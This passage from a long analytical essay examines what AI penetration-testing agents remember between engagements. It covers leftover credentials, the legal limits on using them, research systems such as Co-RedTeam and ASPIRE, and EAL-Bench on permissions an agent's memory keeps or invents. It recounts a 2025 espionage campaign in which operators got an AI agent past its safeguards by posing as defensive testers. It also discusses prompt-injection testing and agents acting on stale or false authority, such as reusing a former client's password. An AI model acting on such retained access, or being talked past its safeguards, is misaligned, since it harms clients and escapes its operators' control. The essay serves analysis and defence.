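One is that people forget. A tester who used a random 20-character password in March will almost certainly have forgotten it by May, but may well remember that a certain hospital had left its backup server unprotected. Forgetting therefore protects credentials better than it protects target knowledge. An agent with a memory store can keep both exactly. Even if its summaries lose some details, they may keep the password, as in the retailer's case.

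People also see a limited number of clients, and they do not share one memory. For the European bank tests, the active phase alone lasts at least 12 weeks, so a team that handles one at a time can finish at most four a year. Even with much shorter tests, separate memories make a large difference. Take an invented firm with 100 testers, each of whom does 50 one-week tests a year for 50 different clients, without sharing notes. A tester can carry something from one client to another only after working for both. The number of such pairs for each tester is

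50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

which makes 122,500 pairs for the whole firm. Now suppose that 100 copies of an agent do the same 5,000 tests with one shared memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of weeks, any of the 100 clients in the earlier week can affect any of the 100 in the later week. That gives

1,225 × 100 × 100 = 12,250,000

pairs, or 100 times as many for the same amount of work. If one pair in a thousand has something in common that would let the tester in, such as a supplier's password, the human firm has about 120 risky pairs and the agents have 12,250. The numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two totals always equals the number of copies that share the memory. If each copy had its own memory, the agents would be no worse than the people in this respect. Conversely, human testers who put clients' secrets in a shared file would lose most of their advantage.

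Personal liability is the hardest protection to transfer to agents. A human tester who misuses a client's password may lose their job and reputation and face prosecution. An agent cannot sign a confidentiality agreement or suffer for breaking one. The contract still binds the operator, and the ECB's model terms call for one person at the provider to be accountable throughout. That can work for agents too, if the accountable person can find out what all copies of the agent have stored. But using agents removes the human tester who would recognize an old client's password and refuse to use it. An agent might also refuse, but only if it can tell where the password came from.

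The model terms also require the bank to agree to any replacement on the testing team. This is easy to apply to three named people, but it is much less clear whether starting fifty more copies of an agent, or switching to a newer model, counts as a change of personnel.

The last difference favors agents. The rules don't cover what human testers remember, because it can't be deleted, but an operator can delete an agent's memory store. Read literally, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's requirement to destroy all data gathered already covers such a store. So does the EU regulation's requirement to delete "information related to passwords", which would include an agent's notes and summaries. Neither text mentions AI agents, but this seems a natural interpretation. Under it, an operator that trains its model on transcripts of past tests might have to go back to an earlier version of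 the model.

Existing deletion practices would also need to change. Wiping a human tester's laptop between jobs removes nearly everything except what the tester remembers. If an agent's memory is in a database elsewhere, wiping the machine it runs on leaves that memory intact, and the client's expert checking the deletion would have to know about the database and its backups.

### Experience as part of what clients buy

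The main objection to making agents forget is that clients pay for experience, and the standards support this objection. The EU regulation requires outside testers to have at least five references from earlier assignments, a manager with at least five years of experience, and other team members with at least two. The ECB says mature providers have generally worked for a broad range of institutions, and suggests asking whether a provider can demonstrate weaknesses it has found in "other similar environments". The card industry's standard, reproduced in Securitm's *Requirement 11.4*, calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" in which testers draw on their knowledge of systems. An agent that starts every job with an empty memory may repeat mistakes at the client's expense.

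Yet the ECB's guidance also advises against using one bank's information in work for others. A tester can follow this advice and still bring general technique from earlier engagements. But when a bank asks about similar environments, a detailed answer could reveal another bank's weaknesses. Under the ECB's model terms, the provider reports flaws in widely used products to the maker, and once the maker has published a fix, any tester can use the knowledge. There is no equivalent process for a mistake in one bank's own setup, which the provider can describe only in terms general enough to fit many banks.

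The advice to change providers for every test also suggests that a tester's experience with many banks is more useful to a client than detailed memory of its own systems. But the EU regulation also requires testers to know the business of the bank they are testing.

Agents may need their old clients' data less than people do. People learn this trade largely by working for clients, so their skill and their memories of particular jobs develop together, whereas an agent gets much of its skill from training before it has any clients. The strong scores of general coding agents in Peng and colleagues' comparison are consistent with this, but they do not show how much an agent would improve after a year of real engagements, or how much of that improvement would remain if the operator removed everything that identifies a client. Until operators measure this, they cannot tell clients how much worse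 an agent would perform after forgetting their data.

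## When the legal authority to use access ends

Whoever grants legal authority to enter a computer, such as the system's owner or a government minister, can set who holds it, what it is for, and when it starts and ends. The law determines whatever the grant leaves open. None of the statutes, rulings and official guidance discussed below directly addresses an agent's memory, so applying them to what an agent retains between engagements requires inference.

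In the retailer's test described earlier, the rules of engagement ended on March 31, but the agent kept an administrator's password for a backup server, and the password still worked in May.

### Contractors under US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization". It also prohibits exceeding authorized access, which means using permitted access to reach off-limits parts of a system.

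In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the CFAA when he searched a license-plate database in exchange for money. He had permission to search the database for work, so he was entitled to obtain the information, whatever his reason. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. *Van Buren in Action* (2025), a note by the law firm Sidley, reports that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the same test in August 2025 to employees who had broken workplace computer policies, and found no violation without evidence of "code-based hacking".

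Purpose therefore matters little under the CFAA. If the agent had used the retailer's password in March to look for something useful to another client, the operator would have broken its contract, but it probably would not have violated the CFAA as long as the agent stayed on systems within the test's scope.

Judge Ambro's 2025 opinion for the Third Circuit in *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* concerns a case that resembles the retailer's. In August 2014 a charity gave a new worker, Jude Denis, a link that opened a board member's email account. Denis quit after a week. A month later the link still worked, and Denis used it to read emails and download documents. A friend, Frances Eddings, then threatened to release the material unless the charity paid the two of them. A jury convicted both. The appeals court threw out Eddings's conviction because only the charity, as the employer,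 could withdraw its permission, and it had done nothing to withdraw it before disabling the link.

The court also rejected Eddings's argument that permission lasts as long as the login works. Under the CFAA, access is the technical ability to get in and authorization is permission to do so, and a person can have either without the other. The charity could have ended Denis's permission without locking anyone out, and Ambro suggests that an email might have been enough.

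No contract in the case tied Denis's permission to the job, and the court left open whether a contract could do so. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, who dissented, would have let the jury decide whether quitting ended the permission. The dissent gives the example of a celebrity who shares a password with an IT contractor under a contract that states only the job and the price. If the contractor logs in again eight weeks after finishing, a jury could find the access unauthorized. The dissent also treats a contract term that sets an end to permission as an express withdrawal made in advance. On that view, by signing rules of engagement with an end date, the retailer withdrew its permission as of that date.

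Federal prosecutors follow a narrower policy. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter, updated in May 2022, rules out "exceeds authorized access" cases based on a contract that automatically withdrew permission when a condition was met. Once an owner expressly revokes permission, such as in a letter the defendant receives and understands, prosecutors treat later access as unauthorized. The policy does not specify whether an end date counts as a condition that automatically withdraws permission. A tester whose permission has expired entirely would more naturally be charged with access "without authorization", which the rule on automatic withdrawal does not mention.

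Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline to prosecute good-faith security research. This would probably not protect an operator whose agent used the retailer's password to advance another client's test, because the policy defines such research as access "solely" for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw. The policy also creates no rights enforceable in court and does not stop the retailer from suing.

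### Contractors under UK law

Under the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control it and lacks consent from someone who is. The consent must cover access "by him of the kind in question", so it applies to a particular person and a particular kind of access. Having a working password does not make access authorized. The basic offense carries up to two years in prison.

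The person must also know at the time that the access is unauthorized. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, says in its guidance *Computer Misuse Act* that recklessness is not enough for the basic offense. The guidance also describes a ruling by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, on an employee who was allowed to open certain customers' accounts and passed on data from accounts that were off limits. Such an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of the authority. Prosecutors should therefore look at the contract, spoken advice and office practice.

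The table shows how both countries' rules would apply to an operator who knowingly has the agent log in to the retailer's server in May. The entries are inferences, since no court has ruled on these facts.

| What the retailer did | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Set an end date of March 31 and confirmed by email in April that access was over | Unauthorized | Unauthorized |
| Set the end date and said nothing more | Probably unauthorized, but the Third Circuit left the effect of contracts open | Unauthorized, because the limit was clear |
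| Set no end date and accepted the final report | Disputed: the Third Circuit's majority would look for a step by the retailer, while the dissent would leave it to the jury | Depends on whether other evidence shows a clear limit |
| Never had the right to approve access, because the server belonged to a supplier | Unauthorized from the start, unless the supplier agreed | Unauthorized from the start, unless the supplier agreed |

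A client can remove most of the doubt about when legal authority ends by putting an end date in the rules of engagement and sending a short notice when the test is over.

In May 2026, the British government announced plans to amend the 1990 law, after promising a legal defense for security researchers. People briefed on the proposals expected the defense to leave most researchers no better protected, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

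### Who has accessed the computer when an agent logs in

An agent can retrieve an old password without anyone at the operator knowing. A court would then have to decide whose access it was and what that person knew.

The closest ruling comes from Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over a browser assistant that shops from users' Amazon accounts at their direction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its users had. In August the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, overturned that order. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the users, rather than Perplexity,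 had accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling is narrow because, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, the court did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one accessing a computer.

If a testing firm runs its own agent, this reasoning suggests that the firm accessed the system, since it is both the agent's operator and its user. The case is harder when a vendor sells companies an agent for testing themselves and gives all of its customers' agents one shared memory. Suppose an employee of client B starts a test, and the agent finds client A's password in the shared memory and logs in to A's server. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, B's employee accessed A's server, but without knowing it. The vendor may have known that the memory contained A's password, but it did not start the test. The American and British offenses both depend on the person's state of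 mind, so nobody may have committed either one. A might still sue the vendor, and the Ninth Circuit expressly left such claims open.

Under British law, the vendor might also be charged with supplying an "article" while believing that it is likely to be used for unauthorized access. The law defines "article" to include data in electronic form, so a memory store full of passwords would seem to qualify. However, the Crown Prosecution Service notes that suspicion falls short of belief, so a vendor that never looked at what its agents had stored could probably escape this charge too.

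That protection weakens after the first incident. An operator that knows its agent tries old passwords, and runs it again unchanged, is much closer to knowing that the agent will do so again. The British offense does not require the person to have any particular computer in mind, but a court would still have to decide whether expecting unauthorized access to some former client's system counts as knowing about it.

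### Personal data in an agent's memory

Hacking laws apply when the agent logs in, but privacy law can apply earlier because it also governs keeping the information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable living person, including the names and email addresses of a client's staff and normally an individual employee's username and password. It usually does not cover other things an agent might carry over, such as a map of servers or a password that only machines use.

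The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires an organization to collect personal data for specified purposes and not process it later in ways incompatible with them. Article 6 lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection and the possible consequences for the people concerned. The agent used the retailer's staff data to test the retailer's security. Using an employee's password to get into another company has little connection with that purpose, and the employee would not expect it. Using the same records to improve the agent's general skill is easier to defend, though the operator would have to explain why it needed the names.

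Under the storage limitation principle in the same article, an organization may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. A lesson such as "staff often reuse passwords" can stay in an agent's memory indefinitely if nothing connects it to a person. When a tester handles data on the client's behalf, Article 28 says their contract must require the tester to delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the client chooses. A tester that uses the data for its own purposes becomes legally responsible for that use in its own right.

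Moving the data into a model's weights does not necessarily avoid these duties. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that developers cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The opinion does not address an agent's stored notes, which are easier to search and would be harder to present as anonymous.

The UK has similar principles. According to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it a crime to deliberately or recklessly obtain or retain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it. Recklessness is enough for this offense, but not for the basic hacking offense. If the retailer asked for its staff data to be deleted and a careless operator kept it, the operator could therefore be easier to prosecute for keeping the data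 than for its agent's unexpected login.

### British warrants for hacking

States usually hack without the target's consent, so their authority has to come from law. In Britain, section 10 of the Computer Misuse Act preserves other laws that authorize what would otherwise be an offense. For the intelligence agencies, the main one is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which calls hacking "equipment interference". A minister normally issues an intelligence agency's warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, has to approve it, though in urgent cases the approval can come afterwards.

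A targeted warrant lasts six months and can be renewed. An urgent warrant lapses after five working days unless the authorities renew it. The minister must cancel a warrant early if it is no longer necessary or proportionate.

The warrant has to name or describe its targets. These may be a single person or organization, the equipment at a particular place, a group with a common purpose, or several people connected by one investigation. Officials can add names to some of the broader warrants, but if a warrant covers only one person or organization, they need a new warrant for anyone else. Bulk warrants, which agencies can obtain for information about people overseas, are much less specific.

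The rules on what the agency keeps are looser. Section 129 of the 2016 Act requires it to limit copying and disclosure to the minimum necessary, and to destroy material when there are no longer any relevant grounds for keeping it. Those grounds include national security and extend to material that is "likely to become" necessary. When a warrant ends, the agency therefore loses its authority to hack but may still be allowed to keep a password it obtained that way. A tester at an EU bank, by contrast, must delete captured passwords when the test ends.

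The definition of a "copy" includes a summary that identifies the material as having come from the warrant. If an agent condenses its notes and drops that detail, the summary may fall outside the definition, and the duty to destroy copies might not apply to it. Parliament is very unlikely to have intended this, and an agency could avoid the problem by keeping the source attached to every note.

### American military orders and target lists

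Less is public about how the US military approves cyber operations. In section 394 of title 10 of the US Code, Congress affirmed that the defense secretary may conduct them, including secretly, when properly authorized. Section 395 requires written notice to congressional defense committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations. The approval process introduced in 2018 is set out in National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is classified. According to public accounts, it lets the president delegate more decisions to the defense secretary.

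The general method of choosing targets is public. Under the 2013 edition of *Joint Targeting*, a manual for all the armed services, staff propose targets and a commander approves a ranked list. A no-strike list contains places and organizations that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals. A restricted target list contains valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions. The lists are normally classified, as are many of the rules of engagement for cyber operations.

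These public documents do not settle how long a unit may keep access to a network after an operation, or whether another unit may use that access. They do imply that an agent should not rely on a remembered target list. A commander may since have removed a target from the list or added a hospital's network to the no-strike list.

### One password in two state operations

Suppose a British intelligence agency has a warrant against a smuggling ring. Its AI agent obtains an administrator's password at a foreign hosting company that rents servers to the ring. The warrant ends in June, and in September the agency gets another against a ransomware gang that rents servers from the same company. The agent retrieves the password from its memory and uses it to enter the company's systems, the gang's servers and also the ring's servers. The conclusions about this case are inferences from the general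 rules.

The June warrant cannot authorize any of this, so any authority must come from the September one. That warrant covers the gang's servers and conduct necessary for what it expressly permits. Such conduct might include entering the hosting company's systems, which a careful agency would describe in its application. Neither warrant covers the ring's servers, because the first has expired and the second concerns the gang. The password's origin does not make its use against the gang unlawful, provided that the agency still had grounds for keeping it. In a commercial test, the earlier client would normally have to agree to such use.

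The agency is accountable for the intrusion into the ring's servers. Its officers would have to report a serious error to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of these powers, and the people affected could complain to a special tribunal. The minister and the judge are accountable for the warrants they approved, but neither approved this intrusion. In an American military operation, the unit using the agent and its chain of command would similarly be responsible. An outsider might be unable to find out whether a standing order already allowed the reuse.

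Under international law, the UK could not disown the operation by saying that the agent had exceeded its instructions. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on state responsibility in 2001. Article 7 attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The AI agent is not an organ of the state, but the agency using it is, so the agent's actions would probably count as the agency's. If an ally had supplied the password, Article 16 could make the ally responsible for assisting, but only if it knew the circumstances of the wrongful act.

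The hosting company's country has reasons to object even to the part of the operation that the September warrant covers. A British warrant is no defense under that country's hacking laws. Governments also disagree about the international rules. The UK has argued since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, while France holds that intruding into its systems can violate its sovereignty.

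Reusing credentials can also change whom the victims blame. If investigators at the hosting company see the same stolen account used in both operations, they may conclude that one state carried out both, and the September intrusion may expose the earlier one. The gang might instead blame the hosting company or its government, because the login belongs to one of the company's administrators. If the ally had used the same password itself, investigators could mistake the British intrusion for the ally's. The agency could correct that mistake only if it had recorded where the agent got the password and which operation had used it.

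## What attack agents keep from earlier targets

Developers of attack agents have made very different choices about what their agents keep from earlier targets. Some agents store general advice on how to run a test, while others store lists of hosts and passwords. Researchers have also run some agents with and without memory, and the results help show whether an agent has to remember particular targets to improve.

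### Methods, findings and passwords

Peng and colleagues distinguish reference material that developers load in advance from "experiential" memory, which an agent records as it works. Several of the systems they reviewed reuse this experience in later sessions. AutoAttacker saves its successful sub-tasks and looks up the closest match when it faces a new one. VulnBot does much the same with a searchable database, and RefPentester also logs its failures to avoid repeating them. A record of a successful task is hard to classify because it contains a method and may also include the address of the system where it worked.

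Other systems store credentials deliberately. SickHackShark and Tinyctfer make the agent write a note as soon as it finds a credential or a weakness. These notes are for the current task, and an operator doesn't have to keep them afterwards.

Some long-term memories consist mostly of target knowledge. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) give two examples of long-term memory: a database of earlier findings and a graph of the assets an agent has discovered. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but "not yet agents whose authority is bounded".

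### Co-RedTeam's three layers

The most detailed test of memory between tasks comes from He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*. Their system, from Google and Michigan State University, is a group of cooperating agents that looks for weaknesses in a program's source code. It then tries to confirm them by running the program in an isolated environment. A language model reads the plans, results and feedback from each task and writes entries for later tasks. The entries go into three layers:

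- Vulnerability patterns record how a confirmed weakness first showed itself, what the agents suspected, which test confirmed it, and which false leads delayed them.
- Strategies are broader advice, such as looking at a program's configuration before trying anything else. This layer also includes approaches that led nowhere.
- Technical actions are specific commands and scripts that worked, as well as mistakes and their corrections, such as a wrong assumption about where a file was.

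When an agent searches the memory, it gets the three entries closest in meaning to its query. The researchers also load a small set of entries from security databases and human experts so the memory does not start empty.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the full system and by a version without long-term memory, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Benchmark and task | With memory | Without memory | Difference in points |
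|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench: hacking puzzles | 59.1 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| BountyBench: exploit a weakness described in advance | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| BountyBench: find a weakness without a description | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| CyberGym: reproduce known weaknesses in real software | 31.5 | 22.6 | 8.9 |

Memory helped on all four, though some gains were small in absolute terms. The BountyBench scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would with 40 tasks, so the gain in finding weaknesses probably amounts to two tasks. Memory also mattered less than the ability to run code. When agents couldn't run code, success on CyBench fell to 17.5 percent.

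Removing the memory removed both the preloaded entries and those the system had learned, so the table cannot show which helped. A second experiment partly separates them. The researchers ran the CyberGym tasks in sequence with four versions of the memory: none, a fixed set of preloaded entries, an empty memory that could grow, and a preloaded memory that could grow. The fixed entries helped early on, but that version soon stopped improving, as did the one with no memory. Both versions with growing memories kept improving. The one that started empty gradually caught up, and the preloaded one did best.

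The system therefore learned something from earlier tasks that helped with later ones, but it is unclear what. He and colleagues did not test the three layers separately, and they describe no step that removes target-specific details before storage. Their sample entries are about single sign-on systems in general and identify no organization. The technical layer is more likely to hold target knowledge because its entries come from logs of what the agents ran. Co-RedTeam also instructs its planning agent to use full file paths in commands, so a stored command could include a target's folder names. It could also include a password if the command needed one.

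### Lessons about decisions in ASPIRE

Several of the same researchers later built a system with a clearer separation. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. It has two stores. A "behavior graph" maps the tested agent's data sources and tools, the routes by which hidden instructions might lead to a harmful action, and the evidence for each route. A strategy memory carries lessons from one run to the next.

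ASPIRE's strategy memory is meant to store lessons about how to search, not the text of attacks that worked. Each entry records the kind of decision, whether the entry is a recommendation or a warning, the situation it applies to, what experience showed, and what to do. One lesson might be to try a different data source after repeated refusals on the current one. To find lessons, ASPIRE condenses the record of a run and picks out the few decisions that advanced, redirected or stalled the search. In a later run, it retrieves the relevant lessons, then weakens or drops any that conflict with evidence from the new target.

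The researchers tested four attacking models on two benchmarks and measured the share of attempted attacks that achieved the intended harm. Strategy memory raised this share by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was 6.9 points on the first benchmark and 7.1 on the second. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash's success rate rose from 45.0 to 52.4 percent on the first benchmark.

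Removing the behavior graph reduced success to zero on both benchmarks, so ASPIRE depends on knowledge of its current target, which it builds during the job. The extra gain of about seven points came from a memory designed to leave out the details of earlier targets.

Some caution is warranted because ASPIRE's published algorithm describes the stored items as "generalized exploit patterns". That sounds closer to Co-RedTeam's first layer than to advice about decisions, though such patterns would still be general technique. He and colleagues also do not break down the gain by where the lessons came from, and it may be larger when the earlier runs used the same test environments. Attacks on AI agents differ enough from attacks on company networks that the size of the gain may not transfer.

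### Notes on the current target

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested a memory of target knowledge. They added a "coverage memory", a set of wiki-style notes on what the agent has already examined, to two versions of PentestGPT, a well-known penetration-testing system. The notes are meant to keep the agent from examining the same part of a system twice in a long test. They start empty in every trial and last only for that trial, so they don't carry knowledge from one job to the next. The experiment still shows how much an agent gains from better recall of the system it is attacking.

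The agent gained little from its notes. The newer version, running Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three practice machines in every trial that counted, with or without the notes. On one machine, the average number of planning decisions fell from 9.0 to 6.3 with the notes, but each average covers only three trials. Lovelace and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the notes, because the agent never repeated an identical task on that machine even without them. They tested the notes in the older version on only one machine, where the notes nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per step, from 99 to 287 seconds, without reducing the number of steps.

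The practice machines may have been too easy for forgetting to matter. The researchers also tried a longer target three times without the notes, and the agent never got in. It kept dividing the same parts of the system into smaller tasks, but even on this target it did not repeat tasks it had forgotten. Lovelace and colleagues suspect that planning limits these agents more than memory does.

Despite this result, an old client's data could still be useful. Coverage notes only remind an agent of what it has already found in the current test, while a network map or password from an earlier test could save it most of the work of finding something new.

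The newer PentestGPT also has a database that records each finding as an exact excerpt from a tool's output. Exact excerpts make it harder for the model to invent findings, but they also preserve any secrets in the output. On one practice machine, an agent recovered a login credential and used it to take full control. An operator that kept such a database after a real job would probably also keep the client's passwords.

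### How a general lesson can identify a client

An agent's notes can identify a client without naming it. Suppose an operator has tested 200 organizations, and one of its agents has stored this lesson: "Hospitals that replaced their backup system this spring often leave the old server running." The lesson contains no name, address or password, but only 12 of the 200 clients are hospitals, and only one of those replaced its backup system this spring. Anyone who knows the clients can work out which hospital the lesson describes and that it may still have an unprotected server.

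The details that identify the hospital also make the lesson useful by telling the agent when to apply it. The word "often" wrongly presents a single case as a pattern, which adds to the problem. If the agent had stored only "check whether old backup servers are still running", the lesson would have been less precise but usable anywhere.

Separate entries can also identify a client when read together. Co-RedTeam might store a general description of a weakness in one layer and, in another, a command from the same job that contains a folder named after the client. A reader who noticed that both entries came from the same day could link the weakness to the client.

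A shared memory can pass on such information without an attack. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a hypothetical laboratory research group that shares one agent. While one member runs crystallography experiments, the agent learns that person's preferred methods and writes them into a shared "playbook", which may hint at unpublished research. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may answer from the playbook and reveal that research.

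Bhattarai and Vu blame the agent's design in this example, where nobody has tricked the agent or broken a rule. The agent stores whatever improves its performance and has no way to tell what is safe to share. The same thing could happen at a testing firm if one employee uses the agent to test a bank and another, writing a proposal for a competing bank, later asks it what weaknesses banks usually have. The answer could put the first bank's weaknesses into the proposal.

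### What two companies say about their products

Companies that sell testing agents have to persuade customers that the agents learn from experience and keep customers' information confidential. The accounts below come from the companies themselves.

HackerOne runs bug bounty programs and sells penetration tests. Its undated help page *How Agentic PTaaS Reasons & Uses Context for Security Testing Workflows* ("PTaaS" stands for penetration testing as a service) says that "engagement precedent" from hundreds of tests informs its agents' work on new ones. Across customers, this precedent consists of patterns by industry and type of application, such as the different risks of financial services and software tools. For a single customer's program, that program's own earlier findings and results guide later tests.

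HackerOne says it keeps a program's instructions, asset details and source code only for the duration of the engagement. It says it uses credentials supplied by a customer only to carry out the authorized test, and does not keep them afterwards "for any model development purpose", which leaves open whether it keeps them for other purposes. A password that an agent discovers during a test would probably count as a "testing artifact", which HackerOne retains according to its data policies and the program's terms.

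HackerOne also says that its agents cannot see other data on its platform during a test unless the user provides it, for example by supplying an old report for a retest. If so, lessons from other customers' tests can reach the agents only through testing methods and priorities that HackerOne's staff have developed. The company says its experts refine these through experience and do not reuse confidential customer data.

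Terra Security keeps more detail but shares it less widely. The company's *Continual Learning*, also undated, describes "memories" that its agents use in later tests of the same application. These can include an unusual login process, a decoy that the customer has set up for intruders, or a type of finding that does not apply to that application. Agents create some memories automatically, and users add others by writing them directly or correcting a false alarm. Customers can inspect and edit all of them.

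According to Terra Security, memories never pass from one customer to another, and its agents do not assume that what they know about one of a customer's applications applies to the next. Agents retrieve some memories only when working on the same host or other asset. These limits would prevent the carryover from client A to client B in the earlier example, but they separate memories by customer and application, not by engagement. If a customer removes a server from the scope of its next test, an agent may still remember how to get into it. Terra does not state whether memories can include credentials or when memories expire.

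### Records from a 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and got into a handful of them. Its operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security companies running defensive tests.

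Claude wrote structured text files as it worked, which served as persistent memory. They listed the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected, the data it had taken, the techniques it had used and the progress of each attack. The software that the group had built around Claude also tracked the state of an attack and combined results from many sessions. Work could stop and resume over several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

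The files also let one operator take over from another. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its continuing access to additional teams after the first intrusions had met their intelligence goals, so access obtained in one operation probably served another. It is not publicly known whether those teams had their own orders, so outsiders cannot tell whether the handover stayed within any authority the group's government had given it.

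Anthropic does not report that the group used one victim's credentials against another. Claude kept a separate working context for each campaign, but a person with access to all the files could still search them for a shared supplier or a reused password.

The records were not always accurate. Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A false entry causes more trouble after a handover, because the new team did not see how Claude arrived at it.

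### Whether the gains depend on remembering targets

The table sorts what these systems store. Entries marked "possible" are inferences from the design.

| System | General technique | Target knowledge | Credentials | Who can use it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-RedTeam | Yes | Possible, in stored commands | Possible, in stored commands | Any later task |
| ASPIRE's strategy memory | Yes | Excluded by design | Excluded by design | Any later run |
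| Coverage memory | No | Yes | Possible | Nobody, because it lasts one trial |
| HackerOne (company statement) | Yes, by industry | Findings and results | Unclear | Tests of the same program; general patterns reach all customers |
| Terra Security (company statement) | Lessons from earlier attempts | Yes | Not stated | Tests of the same customer's application |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Other operators, and apparently other teams |

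None of the measured gains clearly requires memory of particular targets. ASPIRE provides the best evidence, since its agents improved with a memory that was supposed to contain only lessons about searching. Co-RedTeam's loaded entries, which came from general sources, also helped at first. Its later improvement could have come from general technique, target knowledge or both. Old passwords are an unlikely explanation, because a password for one benchmark program would rarely work on another.

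Agents more plausibly keep details of earlier software. CyberGym uses real programs, but He and colleagues do not say how often consecutive tasks involved the same one. If an agent had already worked out how a program was organized, that would help with the next weakness in it. This would count as target knowledge only if the program were a client's private software.

These benchmarks also could not show the main benefit of remembering clients, because their tasks do not include two companies with the same supplier, or a company that returns a year later with most of its old servers. Real engagements do, and an old password could add far more than seven or nine points in those cases. An operator could therefore probably delete its clients' data and keep the improvements researchers have measured, but it might give up some success that would look good in a report to the next client. Terra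 designed its product on the assumption that remembering a returning client is worthwhile.

To test whether Co-RedTeam benefits from remembering details of old targets, researchers could copy its memory after several hundred tasks, remove everything specific to a target from one copy, and run the system with each copy on the same new tasks. If it did equally well with both, keeping the details would add risk without improving performance on those tasks. If it did worse with the cleaned copy, the researchers would still need to check whether the cleaning had also removed useful technique.

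## Permissions that an agent's memory keeps or invents

Besides passwords and network maps, an agent's memory may contain notes about what it is allowed to do. If a note is wrong or out of date, the agent may enter a system without authorization even while following an instruction to act only with permission.

### Credentials, saved approvals and notes

After the retailer's test ended on March 31, three things could still help the agent get back into the retailer's network:

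- the backup server's password, which works until the retailer changes it;
- an approval saved in the agent's software, such as a setting that lets it log in to servers without asking a person first;
- a note in memory that the retailer has approved access.

The password determines whether the server lets the agent in, the saved approval determines whether anyone at the operator gets a chance to object, and the note influences whether the model concludes that it may log in. None of them is legal authority, and each can outlast the others. If the retailer changes the password, for example, the note remains, and the agent may look for another way in. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that some production coding agents save approvals that stay valid in later tasks and sessions.

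In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues describe permission drift, in which a permission granted for one purpose comes to cover another. They also describe stale authorization, which remains in use after the consent behind it has ended.

Drift can be gradual, as in the survey's example of a shopper whose preference for fast checkout builds up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. Similarly, if a client tells a testing agent that it need not ask before every scan, the agent could record that the client never requires confirmation. An agent restored from a saved checkpoint can also reuse a permission it has already used up, because it may send a slightly different version of an earlier request, which outside systems treat as new. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey deal with the authority behind stored information, the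 fewest for any of the six properties that Ding and colleagues track.

False authority is a permission recorded in an agent's memory that was never granted by anyone entitled to grant it, or that has since expired or been withdrawn.

### How EAL-Bench works

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) introduces EAL-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often false authority forms and whether agents act on it. "Endogenous" means that the error comes from the agent's own records, with no attacker involved.

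The benchmark splits an agent's work between two models. A writer reads a long history of workplace messages and keeps a memory of the permissions in force. An executor receives the memory and a request, but not the history. It can carry out the request, ask for approval or decline. A ledger hidden from both models lists the permissions actually granted in the history, and a program checks the memory and the executor's action against it.

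The tasks cover procurement, finance and cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity tasks, the agent defends customers' systems by responding to incidents, for instance by isolating a machine or installing a patch. Only the security duty officer can grant permission. A single grant must cover the whole action, including the customer, the machine, the weakness and the time, so the agent cannot combine parts of two grants. A grant that runs until noon does not cover a request at exactly noon.

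Cybersecurity has 16 histories and 64 pairs of requests. Each of these histories has 120 messages in 10 batches. The requests in a pair differ in one detail, such as the machine or the time, and the ledger authorizes only one of them, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything. Procurement has 12 histories and 36 pairs, and finance has 8 histories and 32 pairs.

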